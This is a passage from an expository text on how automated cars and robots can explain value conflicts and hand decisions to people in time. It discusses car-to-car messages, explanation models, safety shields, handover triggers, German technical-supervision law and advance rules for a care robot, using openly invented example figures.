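The paper assumes that human drivers want above all to save lives, then to help, then to avoid collisions, then to avoid damage. These goals are good enough for an explanation to work. But the paper assumes car-to-car communication only for the automated cars, and its worked example stops before the human driver reaches the last two steps. An idealised explanation would presumably succeed with her for the same reason as with a certified car. A real one would have to use A's headlights, horn or movement, none of which can convey "there is an obstacle in my lane, please keep right". This gap matters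 more than the one for uncertified cars because most cars on the road have human drivers.

### When the message may arrive too late

The paper contains no figures, so all the probabilities below are invented. Suppose that a certified B gives way with probability 0.6 if it receives no message and 0.9 if it understands A's situation. The message arrives in time with probability 0.8, and if it is late, B behaves as if A had sent nothing. The probability that B gives way is then:

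0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 + 0.12 = 0.84

If the required confidence is 0.9, the idealised explanation meets it because it always arrives in time, but the real explanation falls short. The message still reduces the probability that B fails to give way from 0.4 to 0.16. However, A's manufacturer can't base its safety argument on the message alone.

Faster radio would not be enough either. An understood message achieves 0.9 at best, so every message would have to arrive in time. If delivery stayed at 0.8, B would have to respond correctly to 97.5% of the messages it understood.

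An acknowledgement would help more. A can then swerve only after B confirms that it has understood, and brake otherwise. The swerves that A makes then meet the required 0.9. In the remaining fifth of cases, A brakes and may hit the obstacle, but it stays out of the path of any oncoming car. But the confirmation also takes time, and A may have none left.

A late message can also do harm. If it makes B hesitate, lowering the probability that B gives way from 0.6 to 0.4, the total falls to 0.80.

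The same calculation shows why the assessment separates the kinds of car. The human driver needs time to understand what A's lights and horn mean, and "in time" includes that time.

| Oncoming car | Gives way with no message | Gives way if it understands | Message works in time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Human-driven | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Uncertified | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.46 |

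All three miss the target, but they need different remedies. The human driver would respond well if she understood, so a clearer signal would help. The uncertified car reaches only 0.5 even with an idealised explanation, so no signal would be enough. A needs another safety measure for that case, or somebody has to change the car.

### Preparing the reasons before the drive

A car that has to explain a swerve in a fraction of a second can't start by searching its own software for reasons. Engineers can prepare them in an explanation model, a machine-readable structure that links each action to the conditions that can serve as its reasons. For the swerve, Schwammberger and colleagues give this example of a path through such a model:

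because(evade, p4 and not p5 and not p6)

p4 means that the oncoming lane is relatively free, p5 that the obstacle is far enough away for A to brake safely, and p6 that the roadside is free. A is therefore moving into the oncoming lane because that lane is relatively free, the obstacle is too close for A to brake safely, and the roadside is blocked. In another situation A might swerve for other reasons, and the program would pick a different path to the same action.

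The path still has to be put into words. In the paper's version for a passenger, the car is moving into the oncoming lane because there is an obstacle ahead and neither braking nor using the roadside is suitable. This leaves out p4, the belief of A's software that the oncoming lane is free, although the swerve depends on it more than on anything else. If that belief is wrong, the passenger is heading for a head-on crash. She can do nothing about it in the moment, but an explanation for an investigator would need to include p4.

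For B, the path has the wrong content because it explains why A is swerving but not what B should do. B needs the resolution from the first step of the assessment, "keep to the right", along with where and when to do so. Schwammberger and colleagues require the explanation model to supply whatever content the assessment has identified, so a model made only of reasons would not be enough.

Building an explanation model by hand is laborious. In *From Specification Models to Explanation Models* (2022), Schwammberger and Klös propose extracting it from a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks that engineers may already have used to specify and verify the system. Each transition has conditions that must hold and actions that follow, and the extracted model uses the conditions as reasons for the actions. Engineers then remove what is irrelevant to the topic or the recipient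 and add knowledge that the diagram lacks, such as the traffic rule behind a numerical limit. They can later adapt the model to individual users and software updates.

The example is a controller for turning at a junction. Each car broadcasts a priority that grows the longer it waits, and a car may enter only if its priority is the highest and its path is clear. If another car broadcasts an equal or higher priority, the controller returns to its initial state. The extracted reason is an inequality between two variables, which is fine for an engineer, but a passenger needs something like "another car has been waiting at least as long as we have". The initial state is labelled "far away", meaning that no crossing is in range, so without editing, a passenger waiting at a junction might be told that there isn't one nearby.

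The advantage of this method is that the reasons come from a specification engineers have already checked. The risk is that the specification stops matching the running software. If an update changes the controller but not the explanation model, the car's explanations will be out of date.

### Deciding when to explain

A car also needs a way to decide when to explain and to whom. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) divides this work into four phases: monitor, analyse, build and explain (MAB-EX). It illustrates them with a street narrowed by roadworks, where cars register with a controller and wait for permission to pass. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the other side and her lane looks clear.

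- Monitor: the program records the car's position and the controller's answer.
- Analyse: it recognises a refusal on an apparently clear lane as something that needs explaining. In general, the trigger can be a person's question or unusual behaviour by the system.
- Build: it finds the conditions that led to the refusal. Another car is already coming through, and an emergency vehicle has registered.
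- Explain: it turns these conditions into a sentence on the driver's display.

If the driver asks why the other vehicle has priority, the program searches the earlier states for the event that gave it priority, which was its registration as an emergency vehicle.

In the obstacle case, the monitoring phase would track A's beliefs, how certain A is of them, and what A knows about B. The analysis would compare the situation with the resolutions that engineers worked out during design, which is much faster than searching for new ones. After building the explanation, A would choose a channel. The rules could guarantee how quickly a certified car, though not a human driver, processes a message, so for certified cars engineers could test the 0.8 in the calculation instead of guessing it.

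MAB-EX can explain only what the explanation model contains. Blumreiter and colleagues give the example of an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather. If the model doesn't cover the manoeuvre, MAB-EX can't explain it until an expert or a learning program adds an explanation, and B, unlike an engineer, can't wait for that.

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) distinguishes the context in which something happens from the context in which somebody explains it. In the paper's example, Bob fails to get coffee from a smart machine and receives a notification about it later. The delay does little harm if the purpose is to inform Bob, but an explanation meant to lower risk has to arrive while the recipient can still act on it.

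### Reasons from a safety shield

Recent methods take the reasons from software the agent already uses, which avoids some of the work of building a separate explanation model. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) explains the choices of a shield, a program that blocks dangerous actions by a learned agent. The shield uses a model of the environment to calculate, for every situation and action, the probability of a safety violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold.

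A shield is usually an enormous lookup table that contains no reasons. Rieder and colleagues summarise the table in layers of small trees. Suppose a car is 4 metres from an object and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed. Because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, one decision tree classifies the situation as critical, meaning that only some actions are safe. Another shows that braking is the only safe action because the distance is under 5 metres. If the operator wants more detail, a tree of possible futures shows that keeping the speed would shrink the gap to 2 metres, where even braking would not prevent a collision.

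In Rieder and colleagues' hardest test, a three-lane highway with variable speed, the table had 232,216 entries. A single decision tree for the whole table needed 555 nodes, while the layered version needed 57 nodes for classifying situations and an average of about 45 for the permitted actions. When the car's speed was fixed, the single tree had only 18 nodes and the layers saved very little. Node counts are the only evidence that the trees are easier to understand, because the researchers have not yet tried them on users. Learning one tree took about two seconds on a simpler task, so a car could use the trees during a swerve only if it already had them.

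The obstacle case is what Rieder and colleagues call dangerous, meaning that every action exceeds the threshold but no violation has happened yet. The shield then allows only the least risky action, and the tree shows which features of the situation make that action the least risky. As with the earlier methods, the explanation can't include a sacrificed value that the shield's safety rule leaves out.

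### Reasons from a simulator

A simulator can supply reasons for an agent's behaviour by showing what would have happened under different conditions. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, in which a language model queries a driving simulator. The model can remove a vehicle, add one, make one behave differently, or look up what one was doing. After up to ten rounds of queries, it writes an explanation.

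In one scenario, a car moves to the left lane after another car cuts in front of it and slows down to turn. When AXIS reruns the simulation without the other car, the first car stays in its lane. AXIS can also force the first car to stay in its lane behind the other car, where it has to slow down. The explanation can therefore name the car that cut in as the cause and leave out a third vehicle that made no difference. Without a simulator, the same language models tended to give generic reasons, such as an opportunity to overtake.

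Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten scenarios and used another language model as the judge. The simulator raised correctness scores for all five models, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The judge also used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. Its goal predictions improved for four models and stayed the same for the fifth, but its action predictions improved for only two and got worse for three. Without an explanation, the judge predicted the next action correctly 53% of the time, and its accuracy with AXIS was below that for two of the models.

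These results probably make AXIS look better than it is. It writes a draft in every round, and the comparison uses the one the judge scored highest, while the models without a simulator had only one attempt. The accuracy figures have standard errors of about 10 percentage points, so several of the differences could be due to chance. No people took part, and the language model used as the judge may score explanations differently than a driver would. For example, Gyevnár and colleagues noticed that the judge gave lower scores to explanations that left out exact times and distances, which people might consider unnecessary.

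AXIS did worst in the scenarios that matter most for safety. When another vehicle behaved irrationally, the language models mostly failed to account for this and never tested its consequences. When a building hid a vehicle, they either failed to identify this as a cause or treated all the other vehicles as hidden. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better. Running several rounds of simulation is still too slow for a message to an oncoming car, so the method suits answering a passenger's or investigator's questions afterwards.

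### Reasons from the safety controller

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue based Interactive Explanations for Safety Decisions in Human Robot Collaboration*, connect explanations directly to the rules that stop a robot. Their robot carries steel beams on a construction site. At each step it records the situation, the action it chose and the safety limits that forced the choice. Workers can ask three kinds of question:

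- "Why did you stop?" The robot names the limit that triggered the stop.
- "Why didn't you continue?" It names the limit that continuing would have violated.
- "What if I step back?" It recalculates with the worker in the new position, without relaxing any limit.

For example, a forklift blocks the robot's view, and the robot slows down because its visibility score has dropped to 0.52, below the minimum of 0.6. The worker learns from the explanation that the forklift is the problem, so he can have it moved, whereas a warning light would show only that the robot has slowed down. This is close to what Schwammberger and colleagues want from an explanation, because it gives the recipient a way to change the situation. Explaining is also much easier here than in the obstacle case, because a slow or stationary robot leaves time to talk.

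The paper's dialogue shows how such an explanation can go wrong. A worker offers to guide the robot past the forklift, and the robot replies that it can follow him if he stays within one metre of its right side. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues give 1.5 metres as an example of the distance at which the robot must stop. If that limit applied here, the robot would be asking the worker to stand close enough to make it stop. Guided driving may have a different limit, but then the explanation should mention it. The demonstration is a simulated sequence with three rules, and Xu and colleagues have not yet tested the system with workers.

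### Whether an explanation beats a plain request

Nobody has shown that explanations of this kind prevent crashes. Schwammberger and colleagues say their next steps are to implement their approach and study it with users in a simulator. This gap is common in the field. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches were only concepts, with few implementations and no standard way to evaluate them.

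The closest evidence concerns drivers of partly automated cars. Schwammberger and Klös summarise an experiment in which reasons such as "Obstacle ahead" led to better driving than descriptions such as "The car is braking", and giving both led to the safest driving. So a few words about the cause can make driving safer. But these drivers were sitting in the car that gave the explanation, and an oncoming driver has less time, a worse view and no reason to expect a message.

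A study of the obstacle case should also include a plain request, such as "keep right". The increase from 0.6 to 0.9 in the calculation compares an explanation with silence, and the request alone might achieve most of it. Adding a reason would then take time and help little. A reason might still matter when the request looks wrong to the recipient, for example because the edge of B's lane is slippery and B has to decide whether moving over is worth the risk. Researchers could compare silence, the request alone, and the request with a reason by measuring how much room the oncoming driver leaves.

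### When A does not know whom it is facing

The assessment sorts oncoming cars into kinds, but A may not know which kind is approaching. If half of the oncoming cars are certified, 30% have human drivers and 20% are uncertified, then under the invented figures in the table, an unknown car gives way with probability 0.72, compared with 0.84 for a certified one.

Schwammberger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and envisage a game that models both the real situation and A's beliefs about it, but their example assumes that those beliefs are correct. A practical solution would be for certified cars to identify themselves, so that A relies on an explanation only when it knows that the recipient will respond.

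Certification would also have to cover the sender. A car whose top goals include being helpful is easy to exploit, because anyone who can broadcast "obstacle ahead, please keep right" can clear the road for themselves. The assessment assumes the explanation is honest, so it can't detect this weakness. If false messages became common, there would be good reason for certified cars to ignore true ones too.

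### The system-safety critique

A deeper objection comes from system safety, a field that studies accidents as failures of whole systems, including the people and institutions in them. In *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*, Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for fraud checks. In 2019, 22% of the city's fraud investigations began with the model, and the city abandoned it in 2021. Buszydlik and colleagues identified five hazards and asked whether even the best possible explanation of the model's output could reduce each one.

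| Hazard | Could a perfect explanation reduce it? |
|---|---|
| The data are poor or biased | No. Officials have to decide which data are appropriate |
| Staff can't interpret or challenge the model's scores | Yes, in part |
| Recipients don't learn that a model selected them | No. The city has to tell them |
| Complaints come too late or not at all | Yes, in part |
| The model keeps selecting people whom investigators have already cleared | No. The city has to limit repeat investigations |

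Even the two hazards that explanations could reduce were hard to reduce in practice. One common type of explanation tells people what they would have to change to get a different result, but for this model, one algorithm suggested changing up to 70 features of a person's record.

Dobbe (2022) argues in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that technical choices about a model or algorithm can't make an AI system safe by themselves. This principle underlies the analysis he co-wrote with Buszydlik and colleagues. Many hazards arise before the model runs or after it produces its output, where explaining that output has no effect. Buszydlik and colleagues caution that their findings depend on the context and that other systems need their own analyses.

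In the obstacle case, A's message goes straight to the party whose movement determines whether the cars collide, whereas in Rotterdam an explanation of a fraud score informs people about a decision, and somebody else then has to act on it. The four-step assessment also starts from a hazard and can lead to the conclusion that an explanation won't work, so it doesn't rest on the mistaken assumption that an explanation must make a system safer.

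But the assessment starts with both cars already on a collision course. It leaves out why A was driving too fast to stop, who should have cleared the road, and why most oncoming cars can't receive the message. A system-safety analysis would compare the explanation with measures that address those problems, and a lower speed might prevent more crashes than any message.

System safety can also improve the assessment itself. Buszydlik and colleagues' method distinguishes four ways in which a control action can fail, and all of them apply to A's message. A might never send it, or send it too late. A might stop sending it before returning to its own lane, so that B drifts back toward the middle. Or the message might be unsafe because it directs B onto an edge that really is too slippery. The 0.84 in the calculation accounts only for late or missing messages. Engineers would also have to estimate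 the other two failures before using the figure in a safety argument.

Measures that act on the car itself can also lower risk. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, report that evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions and cut the average impact speed from 18.9 km/h with emergency braking alone to 9.0 km/h. Steering doesn't depend on anyone understanding a message, but it needs free space. In the obstacle case, the only free space is in B's lane, so the two measures work best together. A's message can get B to make room, and A can steer into that room if B does.

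## Handing the decision to a person in time

Some conflicts develop slowly enough for the agent to hand the decision to a person. The agent has to start the handover early, because the person needs time to read and decide, and the agent then needs time to carry out the decision. A value-aligned operational design domain (VODD) specifies when the agent must start the handover and whom it must turn to.

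### A VODD for the motorway

Rakow and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway with a driver on board. The car aims to reduce emissions, keep the journey short and help traffic flow smoothly. The VODD puts all three goals on the same level, so the car may trade any of them against the others. For instance, it can stay behind a slow lorry to save fuel or brake a little to let another car merge. The rest of the VODD consists of conditions.

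| Condition | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The car does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds | The car may start using the VODD |
| Invariants | It is on the motorway in normal traffic, does not plan to leave within 30 seconds, and is heading for destination Z | The car may go on using the VODD |
| Exit: delay | It predicts with 85% confidence that the journey will exceed the driver's tolerance of 20% extra travel time | The car requests the driver's input |
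| Exit: leaving the motorway | It predicts with 70% confidence that it must leave within 30 seconds | The car transfers control to the driver |

When the delay grows too long, the car delegates a decision to a person and keeps driving, but when it has to leave the motorway, it hands over the driving as well. At 120 km/h, the car travels one kilometre in 30 seconds.

Rakow and colleagues do not explain why the car needs 60 seconds before an exit to enter the VODD but only 30 to remain in it. The gap is useful because, with a single limit, small changes in the forecast could make the car switch in and out repeatedly. They suggest that the car could learn a ranking of the three goals from the driver's feedback. Until it has one, it can't truthfully give a ranking as its reason for staying behind the lorry.

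The example has no exit condition for the end of normal traffic. If an accident blocks every lane, an invariant fails, but nothing in the VODD determines who decides next. The general scheme can fix this by linking the VODD to another one, perhaps for congestion, that takes over when its own entry conditions hold.

### Triggers that are too high or too low

The 85% and 70% are untested illustrations. An invented journey shows their effect. It normally takes 60 minutes, so the driver's limit is 72. The last exit that avoids the congestion ahead comes after 22 minutes. The car updates its forecast every five minutes, and the forecast error is the standard deviation of a normal distribution.

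| Minutes into the drive | Forecast journey time | Error | Chance of exceeding 72 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 minutes | 8 minutes | 40% |
| 15 | 74 minutes | 6 minutes | 63% |
| 20 | 76 minutes | 5 minutes | 79% |
| 25 | 77 minutes | 4 minutes | 89% |

With the trigger at 85%, the driver gets the question after 25 minutes, three minutes after passing the exit. With the trigger at 60%, she gets it seven minutes before the exit. A trigger of 40% would give her twelve minutes, but on three out of five journeys with that forecast, the delay would stay within her limit and she wouldn't have needed to answer. After a few unnecessary questions, she may stop reading them.

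Requiring high confidence before the car asks a person to decide makes it less cautious, because the less certain its forecast is, the longer it waits to ask. If the error were 10 minutes, the car would not ask until its predicted journey time exceeded 82 minutes.

Each trigger also implies a judgement about which mistake is worse. If F is the harm from an unnecessary handover and M is the harm from a missed one, then at confidence p that a handover is needed, handing over is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. The trigger should therefore be F / (F + M). A trigger of 85% is right only if an unnecessary handover is almost six times as bad as a missed one, which might be true for a driver who hates interruptions and doesn't mind being late.

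The 70% trigger is harder to defend. It implies that an unnecessary transfer of control is more than twice as bad as a missed one, although a missed one means the car reaches its exit with a driver who isn't ready. If a missed transfer were nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the trigger should be 10%. The formula assumes the car has only one chance to decide. A car that can safely wait for a better forecast can use a higher trigger, but 30 seconds leaves little time to wait. A sensible compromise would be to alert the driver at 10%, so that she looks up, and to transfer control at 70%.

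### The procedure

In Rakow and colleagues' architecture, a separate component manages the handover. It estimates the latest time an answer would still be useful, prepares a fallback manoeuvre, and generates an explanation suited to what the recipient already knows. If the handover fails, the car performs the fallback manoeuvre.

1. Estimate the deadline. The exit comes at 8:22 and the car needs a minute to get into the right lane, so it needs an answer by 8:21. If the driver takes two minutes to notice the message, read it and decide, the car must send it by 8:19.
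2. Prepare the fallback. Without an answer, the car will stay on the motorway.
3. Send the explanation.
4. Receive the decision and check that the situation still matches the one the driver was asked about.
5. Carry out the decision, or the fallback if the deadline has passed.

The first step shows that the confidence required to trigger a question should fall as the last useful moment approaches, rather than stay at a fixed percentage. At 8:15 the car could wait for a better forecast if its next update came before 8:19. The update comes at 8:20, so the car has to send the question now or lose the option.

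The fallback has its own deadline. If the fallback were to pull into a lay-by that the car passes at 8:18, the car would need the driver's answer before then, even though the exit stays open until 8:22. The fallback also sacrifices something. Here it makes only the driver late, but a driverless car that stops in its lane to wait for instructions protects its passengers and may hold up an ambulance. Engineers therefore need to rank the fallback against the other options.

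Checking the decision on arrival matters because the beliefs behind an approval can become outdated. In the earlier case of the lorry and the solid line, the supervisor approved the crossing because the lorry seemed to be parked. The car could have made the approval conditional on that belief, so that the approval lapsed as soon as a driver appeared in the cab.

### The minimum message

Whoever receives the decision needs six things: the goals in tension, the options, what each option sacrifices, how uncertain the agent is, the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers. At 8:15, the driver on the motorway might read:

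> There is congestion ahead. If you stay on the motorway, you will probably be about 14 minutes late, which is over your limit of 12. The chance of staying within the limit is a bit more than one in three. If you leave at the next exit, you should be about 6 minutes late, but the car will use more fuel and you will have to drive from the exit onwards. If you don't choose by 8:21, the car will stay on the motorway.

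The car warns her that she would have to drive because the VODD transfers control to the driver whenever the car leaves the motorway. Choosing the exit would turn a delegated decision into a transfer of control thirty seconds before the junction. Many drivers would rather be late than drive, and a message that mentioned only minutes and fuel would lead them to take on a task they didn't want.

The explanation gives the deadline as a clock time, because "within six minutes" would be wrong if the driver read it late. It also gives the chance of staying within the limit, so she can choose to risk exceeding it. Rakow and colleagues' template for predicted conflicts covers the agent's intention and its beliefs about the other party, but not a deadline or a default. An engineer who followed it exactly would produce an explanation that the driver could understand and still answer too late.

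### What explanations do for a driver who takes over

This message gives the driver minutes to respond, but a request to take the wheel usually gives her only seconds, and there is little evidence that explanations help in that time. In one driving-simulator experiment, half of the 40 participants were told the reason for each takeover request. Each participant went through three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Those who received explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. However, they were no more accepting of the system, and their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while the other group's trust stayed the same.

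A drop in trust isn't necessarily bad. Roadworks are visible from far away, and a driver who learns that the car can't handle them has learned something true about it. But the experiment measured trust, acceptance and perceived understanding, so it doesn't show whether drivers who received explanations took over any better.

Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) addressed that question more directly in *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*. In an online study with 225 people, they compared eight ways of presenting information during a takeover request with a baseline that presented none. Participants rated the informative versions higher, but abstract information about the situation did not improve their awareness of it when tested. The participants were watching a monitor at home rather than driving, but the result is consistent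 with the simulator experiment. In both studies, explanations improved participants' self-reports more clearly than any other measure.

Giving a person more time to take over may help more than wording the explanation better. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the car plan ahead during the drive so that it can predict a handover earlier and more reliably. The formal description of the situation used for planning also provides the content of an explanation, which a program puts into sentences. This approach suits value conflicts particularly well because a car can often predict ten minutes ahead that its route, its rules and its passenger's wishes will clash, whereas it can't predict a dog running into the road.

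### When the person wants to break the law

A handover can also fail because the person chooses what she already wanted. *Law and Order* (Stampf, Knuth and colleagues, 2024) studied this at Ulm University, using conflicts between a car that obeys traffic law and a user who would rather not obey it.

First, 49 German drivers watched videos of a law-abiding automated car. In one, the car drove past a friend who was waiting in a no-stopping zone and parked a hundred metres further on. Thirty-seven participants would have behaved differently if driving, almost all by stopping for her, but only 17 wanted the car to behave differently. About three quarters would still have intervened. Many people apparently want a car that obeys the law but lets them override its decisions.

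In a second study, 30 people picked up a man from a no-stopping zone in virtual reality. They could see a legal car park further along the road, but using it meant waiting about a minute for him to walk there. Each participant drove twice under each of five arrangements, once with illegally parked cars nearby and once without, for a total of 60 drives per arrangement.

| Arrangement | Illegal stops out of 60 | Perceived conflict (1 to 5) |
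|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 52 | 1.80 |
| Manual driving with a warning | 47 | 3.24 |
| The car offers to hand over the wheel | 41 | 3.15 |
| The car asks for confirmation, then stops | 46 | 3.32 |
| The car refuses and drives to the car park | 0 | 3.29 |

When the car asked for confirmation, participants gave it in 46 of the 49 drives in which they had requested an illegal stop. Asking therefore made the participant responsible for the decision but rarely prevented the stop. When the car refused, it prevented every illegal stop, and participants perceived no more conflict than when it asked. Refusing didn't measurably reduce trust in the car either. On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.87 when the car refused and 3.79 when it asked for confirmation, compared with 3.44 in manual driving.

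Participants disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Seven said their trust rose when the car questioned or refused a request, because it had evidently recognised the situation. Four said their trust fell, and one of them worried about when the car might ignore him again. All 30 participants were between 18 and 34, and none faced a real fine or rear-end collision.

The confirmation question was also a poor explanation. It named the no-stopping zone and asked whether to stop anyway, but left out the car park, the one-minute wait and the danger to other traffic. A message that included all three might persuade more people not to stop. Until somebody tests such a message, engineers shouldn't count a confirmation as a safety measure. If a rule protects third parties, the VODD should give the decision to somebody who doesn't gain from breaking it.

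### Technical supervision in German law

Under Germany's law on driverless cars, only the technical supervisor, who has no personal reason to hurry, can approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. Under the changes in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), the transport committee's report on the bill, passengers may also deactivate the car, which makes it stop safely.

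Section 1e of the bill before the Deutscher Bundestag requires the car to provide the supervisor with proposed manoeuvres and data on the situation. The car must also signal the need for a decision visibly, audibly or in some other perceptible way, and leave her sufficient time, though the section does not specify how much. If the radio link fails, the car must enter the minimal-risk state without her.

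Of the six items in the minimum message, the section requires only the options and lets the manufacturer decide what other data is suitable. It does not explicitly require the message to state what each option sacrifices, how certain the car is, or when an option expires. The car has already stopped, so the default is always the same and needs no mention.

The committee also closed a gap in the supervisor's duties. Read literally, the first draft of section 1f meant she had to release any manoeuvre that the data allowed her to assess, even if she judged it a bad idea. Under the amended version, she must evaluate the manoeuvre and release it only if it does not endanger traffic safety.

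The law ranks protected interests, with human life first, but this ranking governs only the conflicts that the accident-avoidance system has to settle when there is no time to consult anyone. The legislature settled those conflicts in advance and left the ones that allow time for consultation to the supervisor. This division is sensible, but it omits slow conflicts that involve no traffic offence. For example, a car may have to choose between making its passenger very late and following a nervous cyclist at an unpleasant but legal distance. Section 1e doesn't require the car to consult anyone in that case, though a VODD could require a handover.

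### When too many cars ask at once

A deadline is useful only if somebody is free to answer. If a supervisor needs two minutes per request on average and requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give the following waiting times before she opens a request.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time taken up | Average wait | Requests that wait over 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 minute | 9% |
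| 20 | 67% | 4 minutes | 34% |
| 28 | 93% | 28 minutes | 82% |

In the lorry case, the car had to leave within four minutes for the passenger to catch her train. A supervisor who receives 20 requests an hour and is idle for a third of her shift would still open a third of the messages with that deadline too late. A manager who judges staffing by how busy people look would probably think the supervisor had time for more cars.

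A lower trigger makes each car more likely to ask for help in time, but it also produces more requests, and each extra request lengthens the wait for the others. Engineers therefore need to know the size of the fleet and the number of supervisors before choosing the trigger for any one car.

The table's figures are also too optimistic for bad days, because they assume that the cars get into difficulty independently. If a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a city and 100 cars ask for help at once, the last one waits more than three hours. The cars could sort the queue by deadline and by who is in danger, so that a car blocking a fire station comes before one in a side street. A supervisor could also clear the queue quickly by giving one answer to all the cars that face the same conflict, but if that answer is wrong, all of those cars will act on it.

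The better remedy is to make most of these requests unnecessary. Engineers can foresee that traffic lights will sometimes go dark, so they can decide beforehand how a car should cross a junction when that happens and add the rule to its VODD. The supervisor can then attend to the junctions where the rule doesn't work.

### Deciding before the conflict arises

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) develop this approach for a care robot whose user refuses her medicine. The robot has to respect her autonomy and prevent harm to her, and it can't do both. The researchers hold that people make the moral choice in advance and the robot only carries it out.

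Townsend and colleagues work out where people are needed with a decision ladder, a diagram psychologists use to analyse how experts make decisions. The left side climbs from an alert (it is time for the medicine) through observation (the user refuses) to a diagnosis (the medicine is critical). At the top, somebody compares the options with the goals. The right side descends from the chosen option to the steps for carrying it out. Townsend and colleagues give both sides to the robot and the top to doctors, nurses, carers and patients. They ask these people to choose as if they did not know whether they would be the patient themselves, a test of fairness taken from the philosopher John Rawls.

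The result is a set of rules of the form "when A, then B, unless C". The "unless" part, called a defeater, describes when the rule gives way to another one. For the robot there are four cases:

| Medicine | Circumstances | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | High urgency | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
| Critical | Moderate or low urgency | Holds off for two hours, then does the same |
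| Not critical | Fewer than ten refusals in a row | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | Ten refusals in a row | Calls support and restarts the count |

Settling the conflict in advance avoids the queue and gives people time to think, but the risk then lies in how the rules are worded. Townsend and colleagues first write each rule as a sentence and then translate it into a formal language the robot can process. Under the sentence, the robot should hold off when urgency is moderate, but the exception in the formal version covers only urgency below medium, so at medium urgency the robot would give the medicine within a minute. A nurse who had approved the sentence would not have approved that action. People who decide in advance therefore need to see how the robot applies the rule, for example in a simulation of all four cases, as well as read its text.

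The rule for urgent, critical medicine, such as the paper's example of insulin, has a more serious problem. A person with diabetes may refuse insulin because she hasn't eaten, in which case an injection could cause dangerously low blood sugar. Her refusal is therefore evidence that the harm the robot is trying to prevent may not exist. The rule needs another defeater, and the robot needs to ask her why she is refusing. Calling support doesn't solve this, because the robot gives the medicine at the same time, so whoever answers the call has no chance to make the decision.

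Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a complete list of defeaters. They consulted lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists on how to format the rules, but left it to future work to gather stakeholders' input for the decision ladders. The four rules therefore don't reflect what patients or nurses would choose. Townsend and colleagues also argue that people should stay at the top of the ladder because autonomous agents can't yet weigh options in their wider context. That is quickly becoming less true. A stronger argument is that a patient is entitled to a say in how others treat her, however well a robot can reason.

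An agent will sometimes face a case that nobody imagined when writing its rules. Jones and colleagues outline a process in which the agent recognises that the conflict is new, identifies its type, looks for further information that might be relevant, compares possible actions, and carries one out while monitoring whether the conflict goes away. They intend the agent to do all this by itself, but the moment it recognises a new conflict is also a natural time to hand the decision to a person. If there is time to ask, the person can supply the missing defeater. Otherwise, the agent can act on its own judgement and flag the case so that somebody can write the rule before a similar case arises.

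### Responsibility without control

A supervisor whose name is on an approval made the decision only if she could realistically have decided otherwise. For that, she needs enough time, at least one acceptable alternative, enough evidence to question the car's account, and the power to change what the car does by refusing.

German law meets some of these conditions better than others. The car stays where it is unless the supervisor releases it, so her refusal counts. She can also deactivate the car at any time, and the manufacturer must offer training in how the driving functions work. But sections 1e and 1f of the bill don't limit how many cars she may supervise, and a supervisor who gets 28 requests an hour has little time to question any of them.

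The records could make her position worse. The bill before the Bundestag requires the keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres and any commands sent to the car from outside, but it does not list the message the car sent her. After a collision, an investigator could see that she approved the crossing at 8:16 but not that the message had described the lorry as parked. The committee's amendments let injured people demand the stored data when they need it for a claim, so this one-sided record could end up in court. Storing each message with its answer would cost almost nothing.

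Money is a smaller problem than blame because the enacted law requires the registered keeper to take out additional liability insurance for the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021). The committee also changed the keeper's duty from performing the supervisor's tasks to ensuring that somebody performs them, which makes it easier to buy supervision from another company. Bitkom wants to go further and have an organisation hold the supervisor's role, with clearly assigned operational tasks for its staff. A good argument for this is that the company decides how many cars each person watches and how the messages look. The company should then answer for approvals that its staff had no time to consider, as well as those they considered badly.

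A fleet operator can test whether its supervisors have real control by mixing simulated proposals with a visible flaw into training shifts, at the normal workload, and seeing whether the supervisors reject them. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell, because if supervisors approve 999 of every 1,000 proposals, either the proposals are excellent or nobody is checking them.

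## Correcting the agent after the event

When an agent has given up the wrong goal, engineers have to find out why and change the agent so that it chooses better next time. Rakow and colleagues describe a close overtake of a cyclist that shows how to do this. In the version below, the vehicle is a delivery van, the figures are hypothetical, and the cyclist complains to the operator two days later.

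### Why distance and speed are not enough

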